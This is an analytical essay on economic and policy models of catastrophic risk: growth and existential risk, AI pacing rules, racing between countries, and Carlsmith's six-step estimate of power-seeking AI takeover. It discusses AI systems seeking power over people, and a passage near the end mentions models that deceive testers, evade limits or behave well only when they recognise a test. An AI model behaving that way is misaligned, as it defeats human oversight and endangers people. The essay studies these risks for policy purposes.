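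Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate the model with a gamma of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. In this simulation, the hazard peaks in about 25 years and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. The 65% is an illustration, because they chose the year of the peak partly to make the graph clear. Adding a sudden technological leap equal to ten years of growth raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the hazard in every future year by about 2.6% of its value would raise it by the same amount.

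In this model, a society far enough in the future devotes nearly everything it could produce to avoiding its own destruction. With the simulation's numbers, the share of potential consumption that people actually consume eventually halves about every 58 years. Consumption still grows, but by 0.8% a year instead of 2%.

### When speed adds to the danger

The main result applies only when all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of technological progress. In that case, making the dangerous technology grow faster raises cumulative risk from finite to infinite, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

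The earlier example shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose safety arrives in year 30 because it depends on research or treaties that nobody has accelerated. At double speed, humanity reaches the 2% level after 10 years and stays there for 20. Its chance of surviving is 60%, compared with 67% at normal speed. Stopping at the first level would have been better than either.

Danger may also come from the advances themselves, as when a virology lab releases a new pathogen or a company switches on a system whose behavior it cannot predict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and it passes once the world has got through the event. Jones's one-time gamble on AI is an example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilization. Drawing faster doesn't change which balls are in the urn.

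To cover such cases, they multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If zeta is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, so cumulative risk stays the same. If zeta is 2, perhaps because experiments run at the same time can't inform one another, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and doubles cumulative risk. The table applies these assumptions to the 30-year example.

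| Source of the danger | Survival at normal speed | At double speed | If technology stops now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at each level, and safety comes with technology | 67% | 82% | 0% |
| Time at each level, and safety comes in year 30 regardless | 67% | 60% | 74% |
| Each advance, with zeta of 1 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Each advance, with zeta of 2 | 67% | 44% | 100% |

All four rows start from the same 67%, but the best choice in the first row is the worst in the second and fourth. Using the result requires deciding which row describes the technology in question, and the equations do not help with that decision.

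The real world presumably contains both kinds of risk. Let *s* be the yearly state risk today, *c* the yearly transition risk at today's speed, and *m* the speed as a multiple of today's. If zeta is 2, cumulative risk is proportional to

$$\frac{s+c\,m^2}{m}=\frac{s}{m}+c\,m$$

which is lowest when $m=\sqrt{s/c}$. If existing technology accounts for four fifths of today's danger and new experiments for one fifth, the safest speed is twice today's. Someone who thinks that the development of frontier AI is now 25 times as dangerous as everything already in place would get a fifth of today's speed. As long as there is any state risk at all, the safest speed is above zero, because a society that crawls forward spends too long at every level. This formula is a simplification, since it keeps the ratio of the two risks the same at every level, but it makes the disagreement very specific. Two people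 can settle on a speed if they can agree on *s*/*c* and on zeta.

By similar arithmetic, a ten-year halt to all technological development would add ten years of state risk, or about one percentage point at a hazard of 0.1% a year. If the specialists' 3% estimate for extinction from AI is a transition risk, the halt would offset this added risk if it let researchers cut the AI risk by a third.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth can be safer even when zeta is above 1, if a planner responds to the danger. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner gives up more consumption that year to reduce the risk. Once the planner has begun doing this, acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as zeta is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Before then, the threshold is still 1, and in their simulation the planner doesn't begin for about 25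 years.

The higher threshold also depends on one sacrifice protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way because it costs the same whether one lab or ten are working with dangerous viruses, whereas each lab needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this limit and call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

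### How the claim narrowed

Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) as a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with Trammell as his supervisor. In that version, the economy has one sector for consumer goods and another for safety goods. The hazard rises with total consumption and falls with total safety spending, so the outcome depends on how risk changes when both grow in proportion. If risk falls, the outlook is good even without any special concern for safety. If risk rises moderately, the hazard rises and then falls. If risk rises greatly, catastrophe may be impossible to avoid.

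Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth increases risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and that "even short-term stagnation" could substantially damage them. The abstract of the working paper, Aschenbrenner (2020), repeats this almost word for word. In *Securing posterity*, an article for the magazine Works in Progress, he wrote more bluntly that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

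The most productive objection came from a forum user called riceissa in November 2019. riceissa asked why, in the draft's graph, faster growth squeezes the hazard curve sideways without also making it taller, and compared this to whether one gets wetter walking or running through rain. riceissa thought the hazard would surely drop near zero if invention stopped for a thousand years, since no new dangerous technology would appear, and also mentioned Bostrom's urn.

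Trammell replied six months later and agreed that the hazard also depends on "experiments that might go wrong", which the model left out. But he thought most of the present danger came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. He guessed that if the hazard were now 1% a century, halting growth would cut it only to about 0.8%. riceissa had started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 19% for all man-made risks over the next century and removed the risks that needed new technology, which left between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell pointed out that Ord's figure mostly reflects technologies not yet developed. riceissa accepted this and asked only where the 0.8% came from.

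This is about the closest the record comes to two people using a model to find a crux. They began with opposite intuitions about stagnation and narrowed their disagreement to one quantity, the share of today's hazard that would remain if progress stopped, though neither had data on it. The 2024 paper has a section on transition risk, which the 2019 draft lacked.

The wording of the main claim also became more careful. In one abstract of their working paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) wrote that acceleration "typically decreases" the risk of catastrophe. In a later abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) limited the claim to a "sector-neutral acceleration", which speeds up everything equally. By the conference in January 2025, they had added the condition that society regulates technology optimally.

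In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) changed their question to which growth rate minimizes risk, and answered that it "is typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk until it reaches that rate, after which more consumption comes with more risk. They therefore no longer need to claim that faster growth is always safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter article for business readers, quotes their explanation that the best rate can be finite when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

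It is hard to say which critics prompted this. riceissa's objection matches the transition-risk section, and Trammell's reply shows he accepted it. Thorstad is the only critic of the earlier draft whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer by name in the 2024 paper. The later emphasis on stagnation being unsafe reads like a reply to Jones, whom they thank for comments. No published statement explains the 2025 change of wording.

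### Will the danger end?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the time of perils hypothesis, the view that humanity faces high risk now but very low risk later. If the risk of extinction instead stayed at 20% a century forever, humanity would survive only about four more centuries on average, so preventing a catastrophe this century would protect a fairly short future.

According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper "High Risk, Low Reward", he considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for the hypothesis. But he objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from advances in technology. If so, a society that becomes less eager to consume would have no strong reason to become safer.

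Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied in a footnote that their new model is robust to this criticism. They are partly right, because technology in the new model raises the hazard directly. But the only way to lower the hazard is still to give up consumption, and a lab making a deadly virus contributes almost nothing to consumption. Rich societies could spend more on detecting the virus, but nobody knows whether detection would keep up.

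The model assumes that β exceeds α, which means that a society can always make itself safer by holding consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. That might not be true if a technology let any small group kill everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, and that growth would make no difference to the outcome. They give reasons for some of their assumptions about the hazard, including diminishing returns to safety spending, but they assume that β exceeds α because survival would otherwise be impossible. In the model, Thorstad's doubt is about whether this assumption holds. Nobody has measured α or β, but the model at least makes clear exactly what his critics and supporters disagree about.

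### Would rich societies pay?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about catastrophic risk, made the most serious objection to the second mechanism. A forum user called Buck quoted it in the 2019 thread. The model assumes that a single planner sets safety policy by weighing the whole world's consumption against the danger, which Shulman calls "assuming away approximately all of the problem". If policy worked that way, he writes, there would be no nuclear arsenals, and the world would have used the warning from SARS to stop COVID-19. Countries spend on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting richer does not remove that fear.

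The model can account for part of this objection. In 2019 Trammell suggested comparing the value of faster growth with the value of international coordination, and the 2024 simulation's numbers allow a rough comparison. If 25 equal countries each decide alone and count only the lives of their own people, each bears its own sacrifices in full but gets a twenty-fifth of the benefit. The hazard then peaks more than a century later than under a single planner, at around 2% a year instead of 0.2%. The chance of long-run survival drops from 65% to roughly 1%.

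Faster growth still helps in this version, but only slightly. The ten-year leap raises the chance of survival from 1% to 1.01%, whereas an agreement among the 25 countries would bring it back to 65%. Shulman's objection therefore changes what someone who believes the model should work on, even though faster growth remains safer. Fear of conquest could be worse than free-riding, because if it prevents countries from ever cutting back on dangerous technology, the hazard keeps rising and catastrophe is certain.

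The history of pollution, where the Kuznets idea comes from, also gives some support to Shulman. Rich countries cleaned up the air in their own cities long before they did much about carbon dioxide, which mostly harms people elsewhere. Extinction risk is more like carbon dioxide than smog, for the reason Chevalier gave.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that they need a planner's policy to be right only eventually. In their view, slowing technology lowers risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of growing rich sooner. They also cite *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, as evidence that current policy is far from optimal. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more prevention, even without appealing to distant generations. If rich governments neglect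 measures that are worthwhile by their own standards, it is doubtful that more wealth will correct the neglect.

### What readers did with it

Buck thought other commenters were treating the work as a strong reason to change their minds. He was glad somebody had worked out the details of a simple model, but he didn't think it should influence anyone's beliefs very much. Alex Holness-Tofts and Ben Snodin reached a similar verdict in a three-part review on the Effective Altruism Forum, with input from Trammell. They advised readers to move only a little toward most of the paper's conclusions, because other, equally reasonable assumptions could overturn them. Their main example was that the strength of safety measures might change as technology matures, whereas Aschenbrenner had held it constant.

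They did consider a few points robust, including that richer people have reason to spend more on survival, and that a simple model can produce a period of danger followed by safety without a long list of special claims about future inventions. The review seems to have lost momentum after that. Its last part, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, opens with a note that it never felt finished and that the writer was posting it rather than leave it unpublished.

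The 2024 paper's enthusiastic readers mostly recognized their own views in it. James Pethokoukis, in *AI acceleration* from his pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, described it as a version of a major point in his own 2023 book, and ended by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. Web Smith's 2PM article praises the paper for making readers update their assumptions, but Smith also writes that it gave "a rigorous backbone" to an intuition he already had about business. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen shares with Alex Tabarrok, contains the abstract and the comment "Self-recommending". Cowen, who complained in 2023 that nobody had a model, is also among the people thanked for comments in the 2024 paper.

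Both newsletters leave out the conditions that matter most for AI. Pethokoukis explains the result with an example in which developing AI safely takes ten steps. Finishing them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to danger. That holds if the danger comes from the time spent on each step and safety research keeps pace. If the danger comes from taking each step, however long it takes, going faster doesn't reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that the result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and that one main reason growth helps is that it brings forward the day "when regulation is severe".

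On this evidence, the model mostly gave an argument to people who already favored growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed their own minds most clearly, replacing the claim that growth leads to safety with a claim about the safest rate of growth. At least one reader became less certain, which may be the better response. In a later comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, this reader praised Aschenbrenner's work and added, "I'm not sure if I want more economic growth or not".

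Aschenbrenner himself doesn't seem to think the result covers a race to build superintelligent AI. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, as Pethokoukis summarizes it, he warned that rushing through an explosion of AI capability under international competition would be extremely risky.

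## Models of how fast frontier AI should advance

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model covers all technology over all future time. In 2026 people in the AI industry were arguing about the narrower question of how fast a few companies should improve their most capable systems once those systems begin to automate AI research. They call deliberate slowing "pacing". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress could allow another year or two for safety work, such as testing models and studying what happens inside them.

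The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post from August 2026, had already set out four options for the US government. It could order a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. It could set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish. It could bar companies from using AI models less than about nine months old to do AI research. Or it could cap the existential risk each company poses, as estimated by outside assessors, at, say, 1% a month.

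The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, considers the cap the best option if competent assessors exist, but concedes that 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours, while the cap would allow a 1% chance every month of something far worse than a plane crash.

### Two promises and one unknown

A government that controls how fast its own AI companies advance also has to consider foreign competitors. It might promise both to keep each month's danger under a cap and to prevent any milestone from slipping so far that a rival takes the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when a government can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

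As in Gan's other paper, one lab shares its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research. The story starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The hazard rate at any moment is

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

where *F* is the capability of the lab's best model, *h* is the state risk of having such a model, *k* is the transition risk of each advance, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Whenever *S* grows by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the hazard halves. Knowledge gained on weak models goes on protecting people from strong ones.

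In the scenario, the state risk of the final model is 2.82 a month before any safety knowledge. (A hazard rate can exceed 1, and this one means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.) The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each. The risk without safety knowledge is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to meet the cap.

If the lab spends all its computing power on safety, it achieves one halving every 2.9 months and needs 17 months in total. The government can allow 30 months, which is the 18 at full speed plus the 12 a rival would need to catch up if the leader stood still, so both promises look possible to keep. But if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take 34 months and no rule can keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity.

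Written generally, the shortest time in which a lab can comply is

$$T\ge\frac{\ln(h/\bar c)}{a\,r}$$

where $\bar c$ is the cap, *r* is the fastest learning per month (0.236 in the scenario), and *a* is the true productivity as a fraction of the assumed one. The cap sits inside a logarithm and the productivity does not. A cap ten times as strict therefore adds only about 10 months to the 17, while halving productivity adds 17. People who argue over whether the cap should be 1% or 0.1% are arguing about the less important number, and I doubt many of them would guess that without the formula.

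### Safety first, then the same path

The 17-month figure is based on the assumption that the lab does nothing except safety research, so passing this test doesn't prove that a workable plan exists. Gan gives a workable plan, called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the lab freezes its capabilities and puts all its computing power into safety. Then it follows the development path it would otherwise have taken, a year late.

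The plan works because the lab's computing power grows during the wait. In the scenario, it doubles every six months, so after a year the lab has four times as much. Research on stronger models took half of the original total, so the same research now takes an eighth of the new total. The lab can put the other seven eighths into safety while it catches up. The plan needs safety research to be at least 69% as productive as assumed. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level, Gan has neither a plan that works nor a proof that none exists.

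The paper's headline compares an 8% chance of catastrophe under learn-then-replay with 75% at full speed, but the 8% applies if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, while the 75% applies if it is fully as productive. With the less productive research, full speed would carry a risk of about 88% by Gan's equations, compared with 8% for learn-then-replay. With the assumed productivity, the risk is 75% at full speed and about 2% under learn-then-replay. Both of these comparisons favor learn-then-replay more than the headline does.

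Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this small only because models and computing power improve so fast that most of the value comes at the end. If the government could be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, the version of the plan with the smallest loss would need 7.5 months of learning instead of 12. It would leave customers 39% of the computing power during the replay and reduce five-year value by 4.1%, though its risk would be 8% instead of 2%. Evidence about productivity is therefore valuable even when it doesn't change whether the promises can be kept.

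I find the 30 months hard to believe because Gan assumes that the lab's computing power grows 32-fold over that time, whatever the rule. It is unclear who would pay for the chips of a company with no customers. The AI Futures Project wants to reserve computing power for customers partly so that companies keep earning revenue. The safety side of the plan is less fragile than the commercial side. If computing power stood still during the learning year, the replay would need the original half of it, and the required productivity would rise from 69% to about 78%.

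### Where the numbers come from

Gan says the scenario's numbers are judgments, not estimates. Nearly all the important ones come from a post by the AI Futures Project, which offers them "for the sake of example" and describes itself as highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Its example assumes 18 months at full speed, a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, a 40% chance under the risk cap, and three companies. The group says it spent most of a week working out its proposals.

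Gan infers the assumed productivity of safety research from the drop from 75% to 40%. Gan treats the project's risk-cap regime as a 12-month pause at the start, though the project did not describe it that way, and solves for the productivity that would make such a pause cut the risk by that much. By this calculation, a month of safety research at the lab's usual level, 5% of its computing power, removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

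If the group had guessed that its regime would cut the risk only to 60%, with the cap and the 75% unchanged, the implied productivity would be too low for any rule to keep both promises. With a guess of 53% or less, learn-then-replay succeeds. Between about 53% and 59%, it is an open question whether any rule can keep both. Whether a government can make the two promises therefore depends on whether the group's illustration used 40% or 60%.

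The 75% risk is higher than the 25%, 10% and 5% estimates that Gan cites from forecasters and surveys of AI researchers. Gan reruns the scenario at these values and finds the same productivity thresholds, but only because the cap falls along with the risk. At 5%, the matching cap is 0.18% a month for all three companies combined.

If the cap instead stays where it was and full speed carries a 5% risk, the hazard peaks at about 4.4% a month, just below the cap of 4.92%, so the lab never has to slow down. Someone who expects little danger from AI could therefore accept that cap without giving up any speed, provided the assessors agree that the danger is low. Different estimates of how productive safety research is lead to disagreement only among people who already think full speed is very dangerous.

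Gan has published a version of the model that runs in a web browser, so readers can try their own inputs. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and takes responsibility for the result.

### A cap compared with fixed shares

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap to the other options, but the cap performs poorly in Gan's scenario when the lab complies in the most obvious way. The lab runs at full speed until its hazard reaches the cap in month 13, then slows just enough to stay there while moving the spare computing power to safety work. This uses the full year of delay but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 64.5%.

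A cap on monthly risk only loosely limits total risk. Three companies that each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for 30 months have a combined 59% chance of causing one. At Gan's cap, the combined chance is 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better under the same cap because its monthly risk stays far below the limit most of the time.

Gan compares the project's options by adjusting each to delay development by a year. The table shows how many percentage points each option cuts from a 75% probability of catastrophe under four assumptions about safety research. A minus sign means the option makes catastrophe more likely.

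| How safety research works | Minimum shares for customers and safety | Pause, with research computing moved to safety | Monthly risk cap | Only older models for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| A quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 | −12.1 |
| Three times as productive by the end | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Speeds up as computing power grows | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 36.0 |

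Minimum shares do well in every row because they force the lab to do more safety research from the first day. The cap beats them only if safety research becomes much more effective later, when the capped lab does its extra work. If safety research is weak, the capped lab spends many more months with dangerous models and gains little protection.

Minimum shares fix the dates but leave the danger uncertain, and a cap on monthly danger does the reverse. If productivity is half what was assumed, the capped lab falls 25 months behind, and at a quarter it falls 52 months behind. Economists know this trade-off from pollution policy, where a government can fix the price or the quantity but not both.

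The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cap because the lab in Gan's model can only move computing power around. The AI Futures Project values the cap because companies could also meet it by choosing safer designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read, or by withdrawing a model they catch misbehaving. The result still shows a gap in the proposal, since a cap leaves a company free to postpone safety research until it has a dangerous model.

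### When to pause

The project also argues that time is worth most near the end of the 18 months, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. It criticizes fixed shares for adding most of their extra time at the start. Gan's scenario gives the opposite ranking. The net benefit of one more month of pause is

$$v=mA-w$$

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of living with the current model for another month. At the start *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Late on, *A* has shrunk and *w* has grown. After month 15.9 an extra month does more harm than good.

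Gan then assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and the best start for a 12-month pause is still month zero, because an early pause already removes about 89% of the later hazard and better research can only reduce the remaining 11%. If instead half of what researchers learn stops being useful as models change, the best start moves to month 2, with a negligible gain. Delaying the pause helps noticeably only when both assumptions hold. The best start is then month 9, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

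The best time to start a pause is more sensitive to the model's assumptions when development is slower. If the full-speed path takes 36 months, the loss of old knowledge alone moves the best start to month 21. Evidence could still inform disagreements about early and late pauses, by showing whether safety methods developed on one model work on its successors and whether stronger models speed up safety research.

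Gan added the rising productivity because of Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. As Gan summarizes it, Bostrom's test for a pause also weighs the safety gained against the exposure while waiting. In his multi-phase model, a later pause can be worth more than an early one. He also lists ways a pause can backfire, such as unused chips piling up and capabilities then jumping when the pause ends.

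Bostrom's subtitle limits the question to "mundane considerations for existing people". Anyone who takes that view has to count the people who die during a delay, which Gan's model omits. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more existing people than it loses.

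The fall from 75% to 40% is almost fifty times what this test requires. But if full speed carries a 1% risk and a year's delay removes the same proportion of the hazard, the risk falls by about 0.6 percentage points, and the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Counting future generations would favor waiting again. People who agree on every number in Gan's model may therefore still disagree about pacing because they disagree about whom to count, as Parfit's example of the two wars suggests.

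### A limit for a regulator who knows less than the company

Gan's regulator is unsure about safety research but knows how dangerous each model is. Real regulators may understand less than the companies they regulate, and the companies may care less about harm to others. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that performs best in the worst case, whatever the company has learned and however far its interests differ from society's.

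In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it cannot scale back down. People can learn which it is by using the technology or by waiting. The company gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator should limit the company to the speed she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, using only what she knows, and adjust the limit as she learns more.

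A made-up example shows why this works. A technology has a 60% chance of benefiting society by 10 a year and a 40% chance of harming it by 20 a year. There are two years, everyone learns which is true after the first, and deployment can't be reversed. Deploying at once is worth −4 to society on average, while waiting a year and deploying only if the technology is good is worth 6. A company that gains the same 10 but bears only 5 of the harm prefers to deploy at once, because it expects 8 from doing so and 6 from waiting. The regulator should therefore forbid deployment in the first year.

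If the company privately learns early that the technology is bad, it won't deploy even in the second year, which also spares society the harm. A company less cautious than society will slow down by choice only for reasons society would share, so its private knowledge can't push the result below 6. If the company privately learns early that the technology is good, society loses a year of benefits because of the limit, in exchange for a guarantee against the worst case.

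The second result is that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. This assumes that the technology can take only a finite number of levels. A tax on scaling up might offer the same guarantee at the outset, but once the company had reached some level, she would see a way to improve the tax.

These results favor a limit on speed over taxes or a fixed ceiling on capability, which is useful to know before drafting a law. To decide how fast the limit should be, though, the regulator needs the probability that the technology is bad, the size of the harm, and what she expects to learn by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit is still the best rule when a bad technology can become good over time, for example through AI safety research. But the regulator would then also need to know how fast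 that happens, which is another form of Gan's unmeasured productivity. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has only one company, so it leaves out the risk that slowing down lets a rival develop the technology first.

### When the rival can move too

Gan represents the rival as a fixed 12-month deadline. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the rival as a player with its own choices. Two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks, and the winner takes everything. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, both countries suffer the same catastrophe, whichever one deployed it.

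Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, *V* the value of winning, *D* the cost of catastrophe to each country, and *I* the cost of deployment. The two payoffs are

$$\text{deploy first: }\ \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I\qquad\qquad\text{let the rival deploy: }\ -(1-\pi)D$$

The catastrophe appears in both, so it cancels when a country compares them. Each country deploys as soon as π*V* exceeds *I*, however bad *D* is.

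Suppose the chance of safety is 90%, deployment costs 1 and catastrophe costs 100. A country will race once the prize is worth more than 1.1. Deployment has a positive expected value for that country only if the prize is worth more than 12.2, and for the two countries together only if it is worth more than 23.3. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region", because a country there deploys despite expecting a loss. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 does not deter the countries, which still race once the prize is worth more than 1.1, but it extends the region to 112.

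A country's confidence in the safety of its own AI makes matters worse. If it thinks its AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%, it would deploy even a worthless AI to stop the rival from deploying first. Tan cites the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, as people who justify racing this way.

The cancellation depends on one assumption, which is easy to miss in the algebra. A country that holds back expects its rival to deploy immediately and with the same chance of disaster. Let *q* be the probability that the rival really would do so, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and nothing happens. The prize at which a country races becomes

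$$V^*=\frac{I+(1-q)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

When *q* is 1, this is Tan's result, and the threshold is 1.1. The threshold rises to 2.2 if *q* is 0.9 and to 6.7 if *q* is 0.5. The size of the catastrophe affects the threshold only when *q* is below 1. With *D* at 1,000, a 10% chance that the rival would hold back raises the threshold to 12.2.

Tan notes that a 2025 model from the policy research organization RAND, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches the opposite conclusion. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. He explains that the conclusions differ because they study countries deciding whether to start a race, while he studies countries already in one. I think it is better to describe the difference in terms of *q*, because intelligence agencies and negotiators can look for evidence about *q*.

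Several conclusions from the other models change once rivals respond. Gan's government can keep its promises by ordering its lab to follow the plan, but in Tan's model a voluntary pause fails because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. Learn-then-replay also uses up the leader's whole lead, so the two countries would reach the most dangerous stage at about the same time. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from finishing, but near the end it could cause whichever side sees that it is about to lose to sprint. However, the AI Futures Project adds that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy or steal. The rival would then slow down along with the leader, and the deadline would be later than Gan assumes.

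Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for the winner to share the gains. In the example above, the loser would have to receive at least 48% of them to keep the countries from racing too early. The second is a deposit that a country forfeits if it deploys an uncertified AI. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the cost of the catastrophe, and he accepts that a deposit that large is impossible.

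That figure comes from a mismatch between his text and his equation. In the text, the country loses the deposit whether or not disaster follows, but in the equation it loses the deposit only if disaster follows. If the loss is certain, the deposit needs to be only twice the *expected* cost of the catastrophe, or 20 instead of 200 in the example. That may still be unaffordable for an extinction risk, but for smaller disasters a deposit one-tenth the size could make the idea usable for a regulator.

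### Who has used the results, and what could test them

So far the proposals seem to have shaped the models more than the reverse. Gan's paper came out in November 2026, three months after the AI Futures Project's post and two after Amodei's essay. The project did use its own simulation of AI progress to forecast the effects of minimum shares and of the rule on older models, though not of the risk cap. Tan presented his work at a RAND center that studies the geopolitics of AGI, and has written a version for policy readers. Neither Gan nor Tan reports that a government or a company has used his results, though it is early to expect that. Nothing in these papers shows that a model changed the mind of anyone proposing a policy.

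The formal models still help identify a crux, which is whether safety research would turn extra time into protection. Amodei's case for an extra year or two depends on this. He argues that today's AI models make the research much more productive than it was a few years ago. But its earlier productivity is unknown, so the improvement doesn't establish a lower bound on its productivity now, and a government needs that bound before it can promise anything.

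Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its testers or evades its limits before and after they apply a safety technique, and whether the technique still works on the next model. The second measurement bears directly on when to pause development. Researchers cannot count the takeovers their work prevents, so estimating the chance of catastrophe from misbehavior in tests would still require judgment. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would also make safety research look more productive than it is.

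A government might also learn about productivity during the pause. Gan's regulator fixes the rule in advance and never observes productivity, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator revises her limit as evidence arrives but has no deadline to meet. In a model that combined the two, the regulator could start with a few months of safety research, measure the progress, and then decide how long the pause should last. Whether a few months would reveal enough is an empirical question, and a company that wanted a short pause would have an incentive to make the early results look good.

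## Carlsmith's chain of probabilities and its rebuilt versions

Gan's 75% chance of AI takeover came from a group that offered it only as an example. The best-documented attempt to work out such a figure step by step is an earlier paper, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith divided the danger into six steps and gave each one a probability. Others have reused his steps many times. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, builds on close variants of them.

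### Six steps to five percent

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans with an understanding of how gaining power would affect those plans. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power and with nobody able to interfere, so a system with the wrong goals has a reason to seek power over people. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

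Each probability in Carlsmith's chain is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole chain happens by 2070.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
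| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. At the third step, Carlsmith expects that building a system that would behave well in every possible situation will be very hard, but developers only need it to behave well in the situations it actually meets. They can also limit what it is able to do, and punishing visible power-seeking during training may help a lot. At the fifth step, he notes that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far from the end of human control. Governments would have a chance to respond, and they have sometimes restricted dangerous technologies before.

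Carlsmith says readers should treat these numbers as very tentative. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum thread where he answered critics, he reported that his low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He said he wanted to set out the argument so that people could disagree about it productively.

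In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no reasons and no new probabilities for the steps. Even if he had become certain that such systems would be feasible by 2070, the total in the table would have risen only to 7.9%, so he must have changed his mind about something besides the date. He came closest to explaining the change when he told a critic that he was thinking of revising the fifth step, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. That change alone would bring the total to 10% only if he raised the step from 40% to about 78%. He had wanted to make his reasoning easy to dispute, and publishing only the new total made that harder to do.

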